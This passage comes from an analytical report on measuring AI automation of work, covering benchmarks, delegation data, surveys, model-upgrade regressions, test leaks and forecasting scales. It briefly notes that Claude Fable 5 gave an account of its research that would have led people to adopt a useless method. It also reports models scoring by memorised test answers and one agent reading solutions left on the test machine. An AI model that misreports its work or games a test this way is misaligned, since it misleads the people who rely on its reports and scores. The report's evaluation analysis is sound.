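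Owen and Bye then tried newer models, but these had probably seen the target paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, so its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol isn't evidence that it is better at inventing methods. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up. Both models still fell short of the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea is hard for models too. With only one target paper, all of these results may depend on the problem chosen.

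*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by a Princeton team, describes a second test that supports the same conclusion. Agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor data. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew they were judging AI-written papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that wouldn't explain failures such as ignoring a strict page limit.

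Models do much better when the method already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. This helps reconcile Anthropic's 26% with the poor results on whole projects. A researcher who chooses the question and notices dead ends can let Claude lead many of the tasks in between. In the project tests, nobody did this for the agents, and one bad early decision could ruin everything after it.

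### Automation and augmentation in conversations

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. This includes single instructions, such as a request to translate a document, and feedback loops, such as when the user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Anthropic counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through a task with Claude or uses it to learn something.

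By this definition, a conversation counts as automated even if the answer is wrong or the user later rewrites it. The measure describes how people delegate and does not assess the quality of the result.

*Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the series, gives these shares for Claude.ai, the chat service:

| Month of sample | Automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 55% |
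| March 2025 | 42% | 55% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

The automated share rose by eight percentage points between January and August 2025, then lost half of that gain by November. The June 2026 report gives no overall share in its main text, so this series doesn't show how the share changed as people moved to the much stronger models of 2026.

Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate far more. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten of these interactions were automated in Anthropic's 2025 data, and automation still dominated this kind of use in November. The share is high partly because when a program sends Claude the same kind of request a thousand times, no user is there to discuss it.

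The fall on Claude.ai is too large to be sampling error, because the November sample had a million conversations. It can't be due to weaker models either, since METR's time horizons for leading models rose throughout the year. Each sample covered only seven days, so an unusual week could have had some effect. Changes in products, tasks and users could also explain it:

- **Products.** People may have moved the work they delegate most to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If 49 of 100 chats are automated and about seven of those 49 move elsewhere, the automated share of the remaining chats is 45%. People would be delegating as much as before.
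- **Tasks.** August was the only sample from the northern summer holidays, and students often want explanations. But if 30% of coursework chats and 50% of the rest were automated, coursework would have to grow by 20 percentage points to lower the average by four.
- **Users.** In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, women's automated share was 7.3 points lower than men's after Anthropic allowed for occupation. Women made up only 12% of that group. If they became half of all users, the overall share would fall by about 2.8 points.

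The move to other products requires the smallest change, so it seems the most likely of these to matter, though there is no direct test of it. New users can also raise the share. Anthropic finds that people in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways, even for similar tasks.

There is better evidence that the product affects how much people delegate in general. For its June report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code for the same kind of output, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. For blog posts and articles, the median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

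Claude Code users choose Anthropic's strongest models more often, but that explains only part of the gap. Among sessions that used the mid-sized Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. A new product can therefore lead people to delegate more without a new model.

Anthropic's report on the November 2025 sample was its first to estimate whether Claude succeeded at its tasks. Anthropic (2026) used Claude to assess anonymised transcripts, most of them from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Allowing for failures cut the company's estimate of Claude's contribution to yearly US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 based on Claude.ai use and to 1.0 based on business use. These reductions don't directly measure how often Claude failed, because the calculation gives more weight to tasks that matter more to the economy. The transcripts also don't show whether users later discarded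 the work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. The work Claude did in these sessions therefore reflects the user's expertise as well as the model's ability.

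### What workers report

Records from one company miss people who use other AI products or none. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that for 20% of respondents, AI now does most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

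The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1% of workers, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and maintaining records at 5.3%. Even if each of the other seven tasks reached 5.3%, the average across the ten would be only about 5.5%, so AI isn't doing a fifth of the work. The question also leaves out tasks that workers used to do themselves, so the figures exclude some of what they hand over. A single poll also can't show whether the share is rising.

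AI usually does only part of a task. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% use AI for that work, but only 10% have it do all or nearly all of it. For every other task, the share who have AI do all or nearly all of the work is below 7%.

Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, but only 6% with no changes. In the MIT survey, workers judged 60% of answers usable without edits. The 6% and 60% figures measure different things, because the survey's raters saw complete answers to self-contained cases and didn't have to use them. People also edit work that is already acceptable. Still, counting only output used exactly as delivered would suggest that AI had automated very little.

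Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks when AI did part of the work and on 53% when it did most or all of it. This may be because delegating more saves more time, or because workers hand over more of the tasks that AI does well. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, regardless of how much of the work AI did.

### Why delegation and ability come apart

People often delegate less to a model than it could handle. They may not know what it can do, explaining the background to a task can take longer than doing it, and checking the output also takes time. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so a better coding model may only lengthen the queue there unless its code also needs less review. Even when a model is good enough, someone has to trust it with a task before the change appears in usage records. In Anthropic's survey,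 workers said AI could do a larger share of their tasks than the usage records for their occupations show, though respondents used AI more than average.

People can also delegate more than AI is able to do. This is sensible when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, but more dangerous when the output looks finished and isn't. Anyone who had accepted Fable 5's account of its research would have adopted a training method that did nothing. In the same Anthropic survey, people who delegated more also thought AI could do more of their job. They may have learned this from experience, or delegated more because they already believed it.

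Users' choices also bias any success rate calculated from records of use. Write uᵢ for the number of times people give a model task i, and pᵢ for its chance of success. The success rate in the records is

R = (u₁p₁ + … + uₙpₙ)/(u₁ + … + uₙ).

If people mostly bring tasks they expect the model to do well, R is higher than the model's average success across all tasks. The size of this bias changes as people learn what each new model can do. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and users bring the old model four easy tasks for every hard one but bring the new model equal numbers of each.

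| Model | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average over all tasks | Success rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 30% | 60% | 78% |
| New | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

The new model's success rate is 15 percentage points higher on the full set of tasks but three points lower in the records. The bias can also go the other way if people do the easy tasks themselves and ask AI for help only when they are stuck. Workers in the Epoch AI poll kept 66% of outputs with few or no edits, but this figure has the same problem, because many of those workers had probably stopped using AI for the tasks where it kept failing.

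## How the cases compare, and how the trend should be measured

The measured shares range from zero to about 85%, and most have risen. When a table cell names a model, the date is the model's release date.

| Series | Unit of work | Standard | Judge | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance project, median 11.5 hours | A client would accept it | Trained evaluators | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
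| GDPval | Office assignment, median 5 hours | At least as good as a professional's | Experts in the occupation | 12.5% (GPT-4o, spring 2024) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Staff task | Acceptable from an employee | Epoch AI staff | 0 of 3 (February 2026) | 0 of 11 (October 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Task in a simulated company | Meets every criterion | AI systems | 3% (June 2026) | Only ratings since |
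| Agents' Last Exam, in Codex | Specialist project | Full credit | Mostly scripts | 7.2% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| METR's software tasks | Task of seconds to many hours | Passes a check half the time | Programs | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| MIT survey | Written answer to a 1.5-hour task | Usable without edits | Workers in the occupation | About 60% (mid-2024) | Just over 70% (third quarter of 2025) |
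| AA-AnalystAgent | Question about spreadsheets | Right five times out of five | Answer key | 50% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 62.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| τ-bench, airline | Customer request | Solved in all three runs | Automatic check | About half (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | About 70% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| AI research at Anthropic | The company's research work | Claude leads, people supervise | Claude models | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
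| Claude.ai | Conversation | User delegates with little further input | Anthropic | 41% (January 2025) | 45% (November 2025) |

Even a single model's results vary widely across benchmarks. GPT-5.5 passed 6% of the freelance projects, completed 24% of the specialist projects in Codex, got 50% of the analyst questions right all five times, and won or tied 85% of GDPval comparisons.

The kind of work probably explains more of this difference than the grading standard does. Graders on the freelance test and on GDPval both compare the model's work with a professional's, yet GPT-5.5's two scores differ almost 14-fold. GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects more often require video, 3D models and audio.

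The standard for success also affects the results. For one freelance project, Claude Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring. The Center for AI Safety found the design much better than earlier AI attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs holding the stone were crude. A checklist would have given the design some credit, but in the automation rate it counts the same as an empty file. The MIT survey has neither obstacle, since its tasks need only a short written answer and the prompt supplies every fact.

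The series are much more consistent in direction than in level. Nine of the ten series with two values ended higher than they began. The exception is Epoch AI's own work, where the tasks were few and changed between tests. The Claude.ai share also fell late in 2025, but it measures how people delegate. Comparing only the first and last values can't show whether every release was an improvement.

### Tasks gained and lost

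Suppose an old model completes 40 of 100 tasks and its successor completes 50. The new model may have learned ten more tasks, or it may have learned 14 and lost four:

| | New model succeeds | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Old model fails | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A company that had handed the first 40 tasks to the old model and stopped checking them would now get four unexpected failures. That is 4% of all the tasks, but 10% of the ones it had handed over. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the second measure, called the negative flip rate.

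Counting gains and losses also narrows the 95% interval for the ten-point rise. If testers know only the totals and treat them as independent, the interval is −4 to 24 points. With the full table, it is about 2 to 18 points, because the 82 tasks where both models had the same result no longer add noise.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), Xu and Wu gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 one attempt at each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 solved 14 that GPT-5.4 had missed, and missed four that GPT-5.4 had solved. Because one attempt is a poor guide to what a model can do, Xu and Wu also put 900 questions to each of three OpenAI models 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant.

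| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
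| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade had reliable losses, including those that raised the average. When Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels at random, their method found almost no reliable changes, so these losses are not noise. Single attempts would have been misleading, because only half of the losses they showed were reliable and they revealed only 43% of the reliable losses.

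Some losses matter only to certain users. The 3.9-point drop in instruction-following almost disappears under a lenient check that ignores surface formatting. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format would break.

These are exam questions, and work tasks may behave differently. Other research finds the same pattern with different models, though:

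- Sheng and Lu tested small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Depending on the upgrade, the old model had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems in one programming test, and the new one failed 10 to 17 of those. In another test, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.
- *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method that clinical psychologists use to tell whether a patient's change exceeds measurement error. In small open-weight models, 21–28% of questions changed reliably in one direction or the other.
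- *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether search results are relevant. All six model families lost some judgements they had previously got right, even when the average improved.

Sometimes the losses outweigh the gains on work tasks too. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows, such as updating an airline's customer records. An attempt succeeds only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 65.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 62.0%, a drop of 3.7 points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.7). In about two thirds of the workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, GPT-5.6 took an unnecessary action, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or entered a wrong value.

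Toloka ran the two models in different months, so an unseen change in OpenAI's service might have contributed to the difference. Xu and Wu ran all their models within about two weeks and still found Sol worse than GPT-5.5 on two of three tests, which makes that explanation less likely. All 11 other upgrades that Toloka tested within a model family raised the score. So a new release usually, but not always, completes more tasks than its predecessor.

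A company can avoid some losses by keeping the old model for the tasks it does better. In the worked example, using the better model for each task would complete 54 tasks instead of 50. But the company has to know which model is better for each task. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, and found none that worked well for every kind of task and every upgrade.

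### Why record scores always seem to rise

A chart of the best score so far would hide a drop like GPT-5.6's, because the previous record would stand. It can also show progress when the models haven't improved. If ten successive models each had a 50% chance of completing each of 240 tasks, luck alone would typically move their scores about three points above or below 50%. On average, the first model would score 50% and the best of the ten about 55%, and the chart would show about two new records after the first score.

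Testers can correct for this by running the record-holder again and publishing the second score. In this example, the second score would average 50%.

Tracking only the record score can also miss progress by developers behind the leader. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, for roughly a year after March 2023. The record didn't change during that year, even if every other developer was improving quickly. More recently, Mantell and Stewart report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the index. That put Google closer to the lead than it had been since February 2026, but the record didn't change because two other models scored higher.

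Comparing each developer's successive models avoids both problems and gives more than one test of whether new generations do better. On the freelance test, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models all improved on their predecessors, but Scale Labs lists both Manus 1.0 and Manus 1.5 at 2.5%.

### Separating the model from its setup

New models often come with new software, longer time limits and bigger budgets. To find out how much the model itself contributes, testers have to run old and new models in the same setup. This made-up example shows what they might find:

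| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 18% |
| New model | 14% | 25% |

If testers publish only the old model's result in the old setup and the new model's result in the new one, the share appears to rise by 15 points. But the new model scores only four points higher than the old one when both use the old setup, and seven points higher when both use the new one. The seven-point gain is more useful for judging whether a new generation automates more work, since people will use the new model with current tools. The four-point gain is also worth publishing, because a setup designed around the new model may not suit the old one.

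The test setup can change a model's score greatly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the tester's most important choice when models act as agents. Using one standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, but testing each model with its developer's own tools gives a better idea of the most it can do.

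A model's score can also depend on which company runs it, since many companies host the same open-weight models. Epoch AI tested models through several hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6's accuracy was around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst.

Much of that gap came from technical faults, such as refused requests and answers cut off halfway. Epoch AI deliberately counted these as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally fixes them before publishing a score. The faults were worse for newer models. Testing a model in the first days after its release can therefore understate what it can do, and its score may rise later even though the model hasn't changed.

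The computer running the test can affect the result. Anthropic explains that if a test environment has no spare memory, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

Developers' announcements often compare scores obtained in different ways. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* finds that only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are comparable in a table of SWE-bench Verified scores that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. On a mathematics test, OpenAI used a majority vote among 64 answers for o1 and a vote among 8 for o3.

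Rerunning old models costs money and may become impossible, since developers retire them. Testers can prepare by running each leading model in the new setup while it is still available. They should also save its work, so that graders can later judge it alongside a newer model's without knowing which is which. That would show whether the graders' standard has changed. This check matters because grading errors can grow with each generation, as they did with the freelance test's automated judge.

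### How the choice of tasks sets the starting point

Some testers look for tasks that current models can't do. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and materials science. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes difficulty as the test's most notable feature. When the test came out on 1 November 2026, the best model scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%.

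A low starting score leaves room to tell new models apart as they improve. But it is weak evidence of how much work AI can do, because the testers chose the difficulty. Kan and colleagues also left out industries such as government and real estate, where they expect the strongest models to matter less. Some models lose points on GDPx because their safety filters block tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a later model could score higher just by having looser filters.

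Choosing tasks because an earlier model failed them can make a new model seem better when it isn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 64% of the analyst questions correctly on average, but its results on 40% of the questions varied between attempts. If testers had kept only the questions it got wrong on its first attempt, its score on them would have been zero for that attempt, but could have been up to about 27% on a second. A new model that was no better could therefore appear to have improved by the same amount.

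To prevent this, testers can choose the tasks with one set of attempts and calculate the scores from another, as Xu and Wu did when they screened 11 existing tests. They then chose tests on which the models' results still varied, and passed over well-known ones where models already answered most questions either always correctly or always incorrectly. This suited their purpose, but as a result their rates of gain and loss are probably higher than on a typical test.

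Screening for suitable tasks, by contrast, raises the measured level. In the MIT survey, 62.6% of the task descriptions passed the screen for work that a language model could speed up. If models failed all the remaining tasks, the rise from 60% to 70% would shrink to one from about 38% to 44% of all the descriptions. That assumption is extreme, but it shows roughly how much the screen could matter. Mertens and colleagues therefore limit their claim of rapid progress to text-based work where models plausibly save time.

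Removing tasks after a test begins, as Epoch AI did with its chart task, also affects the trend unless testers keep counting those tasks as passed.

### Leaked answers

A newer model may do better on a test because it saw the answers in training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. The test's problems come from public software projects, and AI developers commonly train models on code from these projects.

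OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for leaks in which GPT-5 was used to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to elicit details they could only have memorized. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced both for one problem when given little more than its identification number.

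GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a setting to have a specific name that the problem never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's later release notes. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the test, which is about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Leaks could therefore have caused much of that rise, though this doesn't prove that they did, since earlier models may have been trained on the same material.

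Faulty problems also limited how high models could score on the test. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems. Many had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model with no inside knowledge of the test might therefore never score much above 84%. Near that limit, remembering the answers becomes one of the few ways to improve.

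Answers can also leak through the test environment. The Decoder reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because the testers had left the project's later history on the computer, where it read the solutions.

The best way to prevent exposure to test tasks from inflating scores is to keep the tasks private, as the Remote Labor Index mostly does. A test with both public and private tasks can also measure the inflation. If a new model gains 15 points on the public tasks but only five on equally difficult private ones, the other ten points probably come from exposure to the public set. GDPval has 220 published tasks and 1,100 unpublished ones, so OpenAI could make this comparison for each new model.

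### Points, log-odds and failure-halving times

Even with perfect measurements, the choice of scale can change which series seems to improve fastest. The next table uses one year for the freelance test (from Manus's attempts to Fable 5's release) and about two years for GDPval.

| Series | Percentage points a year | Log-odds a year | Time for failures to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (2.5% to 15.8%) | 13 | 2.0 | 4.7 years |
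| GDPval (12.5% to 84.9%) | 36 | 1.8 | 9–10 months |
| MIT survey (about 60% to 70%) | 8–10 | 0.4 | 2.2–2.8 years |

Scores on GDPval rose nearly three times as fast as scores on the freelance test in percentage points, but slightly more slowly in log-odds. Failures in the survey halved faster than failures on the freelance test, although the survey's gain in log-odds was a fifth as large.

The halving times differ so much because they depend on how many tasks a model already completes. If the log-odds of success rise by r a year and the current success rate is p, failures fall at a rate that would halve them in about

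0.69/(r × p) years.

If r is 2, that is about 14 years at a success rate of 2.5%, just over two years at 15.8%, and five months at 85%. The underlying progress is equally fast in all three cases. When almost every attempt fails, even a sixfold rise in successes barely reduces the number of failures.

Percentage points show how many more tasks a model can take over, which matters most to an employer. Failure-halving times are useful when models already do most of the work and people spend their time fixing the rest. Log-odds are the best of the three for comparing how fast models improve on tests with different starting scores.

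But log-odds are very sensitive to grading errors near 0% and 100%. Suppose evaluators on the freelance test wrongly passed 2% of unacceptable work. The true scores would then be about 0.5% and 14.1%. The gain in percentage points would hardly change, from 13.3 to 13.6, but the gain in log-odds would rise from 2.0 to 3.5. The team checked the early successes, so an error this large is unlikely, but a growth rate that starts from six projects is still fragile. If evaluators publish the number of tasks passed and the total number of tasks, readers can calculate any of these measures and their uncertainty.

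### Extending the freelance trend

The scale matters even more for a forecast. The Center for AI Safety describes the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% as taking just under eight months. If the next eight months brought an equal improvement, the automation rate in about March 2027 would be:

| What stays the same | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Halving time for failures | 27% |
| Gain in percentage points | 29% |
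| Gain in log-odds | 58% |
| Growth factor (about 6.3 times) | 100% |

All four forecasts fit the two scores perfectly, because a curve with a free starting point and a free growth rate can pass through any two points. The scores therefore can't show which forecast is right. Constant exponential growth could continue for the next few months, but it would have to end soon after that, because it would otherwise take the share above 100%.

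Chance adds more uncertainty. The 95% interval, which accounts only for the small numbers of projects passed, is about 20% to 39% for the straight-line forecast and 32% to 80% for the log-odds forecast. The dates are uncertain too, because if the rise really took a year, the same forecasts would apply to the summer of 2027. Part of the rise came from better software and bigger budgets, and nobody knows whether those will add as much again.

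IT Brew reported in October 2026 that the best models produced passable work on about a fifth of the projects, which allows an early check of the projections. Extending the trend from July to October gives 21% with a straight line, 28% with log-odds and 32% with exponential growth. The straight line is closest, but "about a fifth" is a rough figure, and chance could easily explain the difference between 20% and 28%.

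Forecasters can also test a method on past data. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 4.2%. Extending the rise from October to February by another five months gives about 6% on a straight line and about 8% in log-odds or with exponential growth. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, about twice the highest forecast. The choice of scale made little difference then, because the three curves are almost the same near zero, and none of them accounted for a much stronger model with a better setup. The curves separate quickly from 15.8%, so a forecast for 2027 could be wrong because it uses the wrong scale or because another such jump occurs. The MIT survey's projection for 2030 has the same weakness, because it assumes a steady gain in log-odds based on models released over little more than a year.
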